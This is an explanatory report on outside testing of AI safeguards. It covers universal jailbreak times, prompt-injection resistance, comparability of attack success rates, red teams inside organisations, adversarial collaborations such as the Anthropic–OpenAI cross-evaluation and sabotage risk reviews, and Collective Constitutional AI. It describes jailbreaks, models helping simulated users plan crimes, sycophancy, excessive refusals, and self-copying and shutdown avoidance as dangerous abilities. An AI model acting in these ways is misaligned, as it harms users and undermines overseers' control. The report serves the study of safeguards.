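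Real attackers might not succeed as quickly as UK AISI did. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt, which real attackers cannot do. OpenAI also argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, each of which gives the safeguards another chance to intervene. This argument is weaker against universal jailbreaks that keep working throughout a long task, as some of those UK AISI found did.

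Fixes can also weaken when a developer trains a new model. Without filters, GPT-5.5 responded safely to 95.8 per cent of OpenAI's most severe biology test prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol to 94.3 per cent, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. In exchange, the newer model was much less likely to refuse harmless questions. For GPT-6 Astra, a later model, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked.

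Outsiders can retest only if the developer continues to give them access. Anthropic gave UK AISI early versions of its safeguards in 2025 but kept a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, out of the institute's pre-release testing. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that the institute therefore couldn't test the safeguards while Anthropic could still change them before launch. Tests after launch can still lead to repairs, as CAISI's did, but people are already using the product by then.

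### Are safeguards getting stronger?

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The first two figures below come from its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the next two from *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk by Xander Davies of the institute's red team, and the last from OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5.

| System | Forbidden requests | Expert time |
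|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| A single model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The rise from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours is roughly fortyfold, but the expert used an already public attack in the first test and had to invent one in the second. Part of the improvement therefore came from fixing a flaw that could have been found without a red team. UK AISI does not say whether the same company made both systems, so the figures may also reflect a difference in how careful the developers were.

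Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". A lucky guess can save hours, and the result depends on who is attacking. The institute's own attackers have also improved, so the figures may understate how much the safeguards have improved. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The institute still thinks strong safeguards are worth having, because making the most capable models hard to misuse gives governments and companies time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available.

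In OpenAI's repeated tests, newer models did better against some sets of attacks but not all. GPT-5.1 resisted 42 per cent of OpenAI's harder set of known prompt injections, GPT-5.2 resisted 57 per cent, GPT-5.4 70 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 91 per cent. But Sol did only about as well as its recent predecessors on jailbreaks derived from OpenAI's internal red-teaming. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

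Public competitions let researchers compare many models under the same rules. UK AISI used attack data from its contest with Gray Swan to compare each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science exam. More capable models were only slightly harder to break, with capability accounting for about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Bounty programmes, which pay members of the public to report flaws, are harder to assess. Anthropic values them for the number and variety of reports and relies on specialist teams for subtler attacks, but it gives no figures for either in its account of the government tests.

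### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Most studies of red-teaming report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a system do what it should not. Two such rates may look comparable when they are not. Suppose a developer has improved a model, and some forbidden requests are easier to get past its safeguards than others. On a single try, attacks on the old model succeed for 50 per cent of the easy requests and 10 per cent of the hard ones. For the new model the rates are 30 per cent and 5 per cent, so it is safer. Testers now try 100 requests under different conditions.

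| Model | Requests | Tries at each | Judge of the answers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 easy, 80 hard | 1 | Accurate | 20 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 18% |
| New | 20 easy, 80 hard | 1 | Accurate | 20 × 0.3 + 80 × 0.05 = 10% |
| New | 80 easy, 20 hard | 1 | Accurate | 80 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.05 = 25% |
| New | 80 easy, 20 hard | 3 | Accurate | 80 × (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>) + 20 × (1 − 0.95<sup>3</sup>) ≈ 55% |
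| New | 80 easy, 20 hard | 3 | Also counts a fifth of the failed attacks | 55 + 0.2 × 45 ≈ 64% |

A laboratory that gave both models the first test would see the rate fall from 18 to 10 per cent and correctly conclude the new model was safer. But if one laboratory published the first row and another published the last, a reader comparing them would think the new model was more than three times as easy to break.

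Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing two rates fairly. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each estimate must be accurate. In medicine, they note, nobody would judge a new drug by comparing two-year survival among its users with three-year survival among patients on the old one. They argue that red-teaming studies often make this kind of comparison.

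How randomly a model chooses its words, which developers can adjust, can cause the same problem. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found that this setting barely affected the average success rate of a single try, except at the most random levels, but greatly affected how the chance of success varied between prompts. That variation matters when an attacker tries more than once. If half the prompts always succeed and half never do, the success rate is 50 per cent after one try and still 50 per cent after ten. If every prompt has a 50 per cent chance on each try, the rate rises to 99.9 per cent after ten.

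In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the papers used an automated judge to decide whether an attack had succeeded. The researchers then gave eight such judges identical outputs from two Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

One judge reported a success rate of 1.9 per cent for 520 answers from Llama 3, another reported 7.7 per cent for the same answers, and a human annotator reported 5.0 per cent. One of these judges rated Llama 3 safer than Llama 2 and the other rated it less safe, while the annotator found little difference. The judges disagreed partly about what counts as harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear, two judges flagged it for violence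 and two others treated it as parody. Other disagreements came from errors, such as when a judge marked refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs.

The human labels came from one person, and both models were old by 2026, so the exact figures matter less than the disagreement. But all eight judges found one of the two attack methods far more effective than the other, by 58 to 91 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's gain over Sol, from 59 to 91.5 per cent, is probably too big for the choice of judge alone to explain, if OpenAI ran the same test on both. A difference of two or three points between models in separate studies means very little.

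### Did the red teams cause the improvement?

Safeguards have improved while outsiders were testing them, but other things changed at the same time. UK AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that companies put into them. The competition data count against another explanation, that smarter models simply understand better when to refuse. So does Davies's comparison of two kinds of request to one model, which took about 5 hours to break on biology and about 10 minutes on other subjects.

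But much of that effort comes from the developers themselves. UK AISI attributes the progress in biology to better safety training, real-time monitoring and more work on finding and quickly fixing universal jailbreaks. Outside red teams contribute directly only to finding jailbreaks, which staff and automated attackers also do. OpenAI's system found the jailbreak whose success rate fell from 10 per cent to zero, and OpenAI attributes Astra's higher refusal rate to new training techniques.

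The best evidence that outsiders helped comes from individual repairs. Anthropic rebuilt its safeguard because of a particular jailbreak, and OpenAI corrected faults in its product's configuration after UK AISI reported them. Staff might have found the same problems later. However, OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and UK AISI's findings still led to new repairs, which suggests that at least some of the flaws were hard to find. OpenAI does not say how much UK AISI's findings overlapped with those from the other testing.

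To measure how much outsiders' findings improve a filter, a developer could train two copies, one on everyone's findings and one only on those of its own staff. A new red team would then attack both without knowing which was which. If the copy trained on everyone's findings took much longer to break, the extra time would be due to the outsiders' findings. The method would be less useful for changes such as Anthropic's new architecture, because the developer would have to maintain the old design just for the comparison.

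### What happens to findings inside an organisation

A flaw may stay in a system because nobody with authority wants to fix it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, for about 46 minutes each on average, who did red-teaming or closely related work at technology companies, testing contractors, universities and government projects. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately, then settled their disagreements and grouped the codes into themes. Few participants came from independent testing firms, so the study is mainly about how organisations treat testers and only partly about outside critics. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the study cannot show how common each problem is.

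The first theme the researchers discuss is resistance to red-teaming. Red-teaming usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when a serious finding threatened the schedule. One contractor's team discovered that it could interrupt the core functions of a weather forecasting system. The defenders could not repair the fault because it lay in the basic design. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop attacking. Another tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Bringing testers in earlier, as Majumdar and colleagues recommend, might ease this pressure, as might giving them a manager who is not responsible for the release date.

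Ren and colleagues use the term "organizational mediocracy" for doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and checked whether the chatbot would produce them. An engineer at an online retailer said the company would not be the least compliant in its industry, but "we'll aim to be the second least". Such a company may fix every flaw on the official list and ignore the rest. Other organisations took more responsibility. A team testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a human counsellor whenever a user showed signs of distress.

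Testers often had little power to insist on repairs. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team was made up entirely of part-time interns. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually moved women into reviewing AI-generated pornography after men complained or left. High turnover could weaken the testing, since people who leave take their knowledge of earlier flaws with them.

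The last theme is inertia, the researchers' term for habits that stop a red team from finding much. Testers who worked closely with the developers learned how the model was trained and tended to look for flaws in places the developers had already considered. Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public, who may think of different attacks. Outside expertise does not always help, though. Psychologists advised on the therapy chatbot, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI gave them questionnaires designed for a clinic.

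When UK AISI tried a publicly known attack on a leading system, the attack got through in ten minutes. One manager told testers to skip any attack already described online because the engineers would have fixed it, but a tester could check that assumption in minutes.

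## What happens when opponents design a test or study together?

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the test together, so neither side alone can choose what to leave out. By contrast, a manager who tells testers which attacks to skip partly determines what they will find. Psychologists have used adversarial collaboration for decades and have begun to study how well it works. Its record on AI is much shorter and mostly concerns forecasts about AI rather than the engineering of a particular system.

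### The Linda dispute

In the early 1980s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda matched a stereotype instead of thinking about probability.

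Ralph Hertwig, another psychologist, suspected that the wording caused the error. If someone asks how many of 100 women like Linda are "bank tellers and feminists", a reader may count everyone in either group, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Hertwig expected the error to disappear with the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", while Kahneman expected it to remain.

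The two men tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each participant estimated only one of the quantities in dispute, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, reported these average estimates out of 100 women:

| Experiment | Other categories to estimate | Bank tellers | Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and" | Feminist bank tellers, worded with "and are" |
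|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 | Five, with a ranking task first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment favoured Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed removing the extra category, and the error vanished with the clearer wording. Kahneman proposed adding several categories, and the error came back. Had they worked apart, each could have published the follow-up experiment that supported him, and readers would have had two contradictory papers. Working together, they noticed that the result depended on whether people were comparing categories, which none of the three had anticipated. They still disagreed about why. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021) repeated part of the study with 1,032 people. Its results were closer to Kahneman's view, although the error did not always occur.

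### The procedure

Mellers and colleagues turned the experience into eight suggestions, which amount to roughly this:

1. The opponents find an arbiter whom both trust, especially if they are far apart in theory or work in different ways.
2. They design a first study, and each names results that would change their mind at least a little. The arbiter records these predictions, along with how each side would explain an unwelcome result.
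3. They accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more.
4. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating.
5. Everyone signs a single article. If they still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a limit on its length.
6. They work to agreed deadlines, since delay tends to breed discord.

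The method was not quite as new as its inventors believed. Four months later, an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had already done something similar in a dispute about how people set goals.

An opponent's main contribution is to the definitions. Recording predictions stops people from misremembering what they expected, but a researcher can do that alone. Clark, Costello and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your enemies close*, argue that the usual reforms in science, such as greater openness, cannot stop researchers from picking definitions that protect a favourite theory. An opponent who must approve the definitions can prevent this. Red-teaming has the same weakness, since the eight automated judges gave different verdicts on identical answers from the same model. If a developer and a critic agreed beforehand on what counted as a successful attack,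 they could at least avoid arguing about it afterwards.

### What the participants say about it

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that nobody's had, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. No one thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no project in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat. Kahneman said in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration* that "people don't change their minds", while one of the surveyed scholars said that people only open them a little wider.

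When opponents design a study together, the question they are asking usually changes. The Linda dispute began over whether people make an error and ended over when they make it, and several scholars described similar progress. Most scholars rated their joint study above their other work, and none rated it below. Of the 29 scholars, 27 would do it again, though nine of those only under particular conditions. Quarrels were rare, perhaps because arbiters prevented them. Some arbiters moved the two sides into separate email threads, and one analysed the data without knowing which group of participants was which.

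Isch and colleagues wrote to 87 people, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration took part, so the survey cannot show how often such projects collapse. It also relied on the scholars' own accounts of whether they had changed their minds.

Opponents may also agree on a test because it threatens neither of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a joint project by rival theorists of consciousness, warns that searching for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to tests of something peripheral. An AI developer and a critic might easily agree on how to count forbidden answers, but would find it much harder to agree on a test of whether the company would delay a profitable release.

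### Forecasting catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used adversarial collaboration to study a question that no experiment can settle, which is how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation) by 2100. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the answer. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The institute published the results in 2024, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presented the study in a scientific journal.

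| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 subject experts | 11 subject experts |
| Median time spent over eight weeks | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| First median forecast of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.10% | 25% |
| Final median forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
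| Median year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's forecast fell by five percentage points, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since the institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader of the institute's online summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of their opponents left out the concerned group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

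As the table shows, the groups hardly differed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future.

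The concerned participants came through referrals from the effective altruism movement, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. They are a small sample of 11 people and do not represent AI experts in general.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and mostly chose ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics said a real demonstration would shift their views, which theory had not done. The concerned group said they would worry less if years passed without one. But one of the top cruxes was expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

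Invented figures show why a good question can do so little. Suppose that one person from each group considers the same crux.

| | Chance of a "yes" | Forecast of catastrophe now | Forecast after a "yes" | Forecast after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 40% | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 0.12% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Each person's forecast today has to equal the average of their two later forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the concerned person, that is 0.4 × 26 + 0.6 × 16 = 20. If the average were lower, they would already have reason to lower their forecast today. So neither person can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, and the gap should shrink on average only because they disagree about how likely each answer is. An onlooker who trusts both equally would put the chance of a "yes" at 25 per cent, and would expect the concerned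 person's forecast to average 18.5 per cent and the sceptic's 0.15. That would narrow the gap from 19.9 points to about 18.4. A "yes" would widen it to 25.7 points, because the concerned person's forecast would rise much more than the sceptic's.

In the real study, the groups also often cared about different questions. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that had demonstrably sought power, so research that reassured one group might not interest the other.

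Past forecasts also do not yet show which kind of expert to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, from an earlier and larger exercise with 169 participants. Superforecasters and subject experts had done about equally well.

The 2023 study examined no particular AI system, so it could not reach even the first of the five steps from a reported flaw to less harm. Its practical use is to people who design tests, because it identified evidence, especially from tests of dangerous abilities, that both groups said in advance they would take seriously.

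### Believers and doubters study AI's abilities

A more concrete collaboration took place in the summer of 2023 between Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who had often doubted AI companies' claims, and Scott Aaronson, a theorist then on leave at OpenAI and much more excited by the technology. They tested the language model GPT-4 on 105 original high-school and college-level problems in mathematics and science. The model could use two add-ons, Wolfram Alpha for calculations and Code Interpreter for writing and running programs. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins on math and science problems*, agreed that the add-ons helped considerably but that GPT-4 often failed to put a problem into a form the add-ons could use. This flaw was specific and repairable, so the work completed the first step. The scores are now out of date because later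 models do far better on such problems.

In 2025 two groups with opposite expectations of AI compared their views of the next few years. "AI 2027", a forecast published that April by one group, predicts that AI will radically transform the world within about a decade. "AI as Normal Technology", by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, predicts gradual change of the kind that followed electricity or the internet. In July, two members of these groups and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop to look for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but to their surprise they found none.

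Carlini drafted a joint statement instead, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points of agreement. Everyone involved thought AI might match or beat human experts on the then-standard benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. But Kapoor and Narayanan think such scores are weak evidence of whether AI can do a whole job, while the "AI 2027" team thinks some of them are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. As in the extinction study, people who expected the same events drew very different conclusions from them.

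Several of the points are about engineering and oversight. All the signatories want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its behaviour may not match what its makers intend. They oppose letting current systems control critical infrastructure on their own, and they want independent auditors to test models during training as well as at the end. The statement, published by the magazine *Asterisk*, does not bind developers, but it may still help a legislator who has been told that the experts cannot agree on anything. It was more a negotiation than an adversarial collaboration, because the signatories did not run a test or record how future results would change their views. They did say they were working on measurements that could distinguish between their two futures.

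Kapoor and Narayanan came closer to the full method in July 2026, in a study with 22 other authors, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the agents' work and rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

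MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that twelve of the coauthors had recorded predictions, with a median forecast of a 30 per cent chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Two rejections are consistent with that forecast and with many others. But nine of eleven coauthors had also expected the agents to get stuck in loops of engineering errors, which never happened. Written predictions are valuable because people who have seen a result easily forget that they expected something else.

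The study fell short of a full adversarial collaboration. Its leaders were well-known doubters of explosive AI progress, the graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and none of the "AI 2027" authors took part. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they sought collaborators who did not all share their views and want adversaries in the core team next time. Newer models have appeared since, so the result describes only what agents could do in mid-2026.

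### Rivals test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external filters so that the other could test the model itself. They exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings and released their reports on the same day in August.

The two companies are rivals rather than critics. A rival has the skill and motive to find faults, but it builds the same kind of product and may share the other company's assumptions about which risks matter. Both companies also knew they were about to publish findings on each other's models. The exercise had no arbiter or jointly designed test, so it resembled an exchange of red teams.

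*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. One version of Claude simulated users and situations in long conversations, and another scored the answers, with the model's identity usually hidden. The main scores were based on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns for each model and 250 longer ones. OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before answering, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users plan serious crimes when the models' standing instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). In the worst cases, models eventually endorsed what looked like delusions.

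OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models, although mistakes by the automatic grader explained part of the gap in one comparison. In tests of whether models invent facts, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful. Some comparisons favoured Claude because human testers had devised the attempts to override instructions by working on OpenAI's models, and those attempts may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses.

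Both companies warned against precise comparisons because each knew its own models better and had more access to them. Anthropic, for example, could not use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning.

The exercise reached the second step, but it is doubtful that it reached the third. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had identified areas with room for improvement, and Anthropic said it had learned from OpenAI about limitations in its own models. GPT-5, launched in early August, was less sycophantic and better at resisting misuse, but OpenAI attributed the progress to its existing priorities and a new training technique. Anthropic had finished testing only about a month before the launch, which left little time for its results to influence the model. OpenAI also wrote that it had already seen similar results internally on the strengths of its reasoning models. The confirmation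 was useful, but it suggests that OpenAI learned little it would not have known anyway. Less familiar tests, such as those of whether a model would report its user's wrongdoing to outsiders, may have added more.

### Reviewing the argument that a model is safe

A developer can also ask outsiders to criticise its case that a model is safe. The best count of what came of such a review is in the model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models. OpenAI reported that outside reviewers of its worst-case testing method made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Among other changes, it added training data on correcting errors in laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test with the current version.

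An adoption rate of 50 per cent means little alone, since a developer could accept ten corrections of wording and refuse the one change that would alter its conclusion. The reviewers' own ranking by urgency suggests that OpenAI did not simply choose the easy half. The changes improved the test, giving better grounds for believing that a modified gpt-oss would stay below OpenAI's threshold for dangerous abilities, but they did not make gpt-oss harder to modify. The review therefore completed the first two steps but not the third, which requires a change to the model itself.

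Anthropic opened a broader argument to criticism in October 2025, when it published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) with one review by its own staff and another by the evaluator METR. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the danger that the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), METR's reviewers read both the public version and the full one, which included passages that Anthropic removed before publication. They could therefore judge whether the public version fairly represented the full report, which ordinary readers could not do.

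The next round was better documented. METR reviewed a version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February 2026 and a revised version it received on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but named places where further analysis would improve it. METR published both reviews, with an appendix on how they differed, and promised another if changes in Anthropic's public version affected its opinion. METR (2026) followed the same procedure in May for Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development.

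Publishing both reviews makes it harder for a developer to correct a weak argument quietly. The order of events suggests that METR's comments led to some of the revisions, although Anthropic's staff may have wanted some of them anyway. As with gpt-oss, the developer revised only a document. Claude Opus 4.6 was the same model in March as in February, so the better-argued report did not make its users any safer.

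### When better evidence leads to a safer system

These reviews could still prevent harm, but only if their results affect what the developer decides to do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has a serious flaw. The developer's own test would detect such a flaw half the time, while a test designed with critics would detect it 80 per cent of the time. If the developer holds back and repairs any model that fails, the chance of releasing a flawed one is 5 per cent with its own test and 2 per cent with the joint test. If commercial pressure leads it to release the model regardless of the result, the chance is 10 per cent with either test.

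Under the second item in Mellers and colleagues' procedure, each side names beforehand the results that would change its mind. A developer could name the results that would make it delay a release, and its critics could name the results that would lead them to drop their objection. Developers might resist because they cannot foresee every circumstance of a launch, and a badly chosen threshold could hold up a harmless model. But if a developer cannot name any result that would delay the release, it is useful for critics to know that before committing months to the test.

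The arbiter's role would be harder to reproduce in AI. In psychology, the arbiter collects the data and can publish them even if one side withdraws. An AI developer owns the model, decides who may test it and can end their access, so an arbiter would need a contract or a law to have the same power. METR could publish two reviews of one safety report because Anthropic had agreed to show METR two versions.

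## Does public and outside expert participation change how a model behaves?

Participatory design gives the people affected by a system a share in decisions about it, such as how a model should behave. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when workers helped design the computer systems they were going to use. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, describe its aim as workplace democracy. Unions learned about new technologies so that they could negotiate over them, and workers sought more control over their wages and tasks. Large American companies adopted the method at about the same time to get better office products at lower cost, and they could consult future users without giving them any power.

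The American planner Sherry Arnstein, whom Birhane and colleagues quote, called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". But comments that a developer is free to ignore may still change the model, and a changed model may be safer. The evidence is very uneven across three separate questions: whether participants have power, whether the model behaves differently, and whether fewer people are harmed.

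### How much do participants decide?

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design an AI system.

| What participants did | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped to decide what the system was for | 8 |
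| Gave input on the model, such as what it should optimise | 8 |
| Took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Could decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had persuaded a team to abandon AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The choice of papers is a weaker explanation for the other numbers, such as the 74 projects in which the leaders also chose who took part.

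Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who mostly blamed a lack of time and money. Some teams used stand-ins, such as teachers playing the part of children. Others trained a model on people's preferences and let it vote for them. One interviewee who had done this for a system that allocated resources found that people first wanted resources close to home but later started to think about poverty elsewhere, so a model trained on their early answers would have voted for something they no longer wanted.

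### Collective Constitutional AI

The most thorough experiment with public input to a language model is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), run by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic's earlier method, Constitutional AI, trains a model with a written list of principles. In this experiment, members of the public supplied the list.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not match by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic data. They admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it, because a trial without this filter had produced too many useless answers. They thought the filter would do little harm because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people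 who have heard of a product never talk about it, so the sample probably left out many people with the least interest in AI.

The participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on one another's statements. Each person voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could then add new ones. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, but only 275 statements remained after moderation. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that they thought a written principle could not satisfy, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. Chatbots then had no means of reporting anyone, but an agent with an email account does, so today this would be a practical policy question.

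Next, the researchers selected the statements that were popular enough. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other, and kept the statement if the product was at least about 0.723. The invented examples below assume that group A is twice as large as group B.

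| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular mainly in group A | 95% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 | No |
| Fairly popular in both | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Opposed only by a 5% minority spread across both | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process promising but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. That objection is only partly right. The larger group cannot simply outvote the smaller one (first row), but a small religious minority whose members otherwise vote like their neighbours would not form a group of its own, so its objections would barely lower the score (third row).

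The researchers chose the cut-off to match the size of Anthropic's constitution, not from a theory of how much agreement is enough. That constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 too. This made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. The scoring rule also excluded most of what people disagreed about, including a statement that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how much the participants agreed, but they acknowledge that people can share a principle and still disagree about how to apply it. For example, almost everyone wants an honest chatbot, but they might disagree about what it should tell a frightened patient.

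Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Each idea counted equally, however many people had proposed it or cared about it. The resulting list had 75 principles, and about half of its concepts also appeared in Anthropic's list. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also contained more about what a model should do and less about what it should avoid. It had no guidance for cases where two principles conflict.

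### What the public's constitution changed

In Constitutional AI, a model writes pairs of answers to provocative prompts, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Further training then rewards the kind of answer the judge picked. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, with the same data, settings and prompts. Any consistent difference between the two models should come from the principles.

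| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

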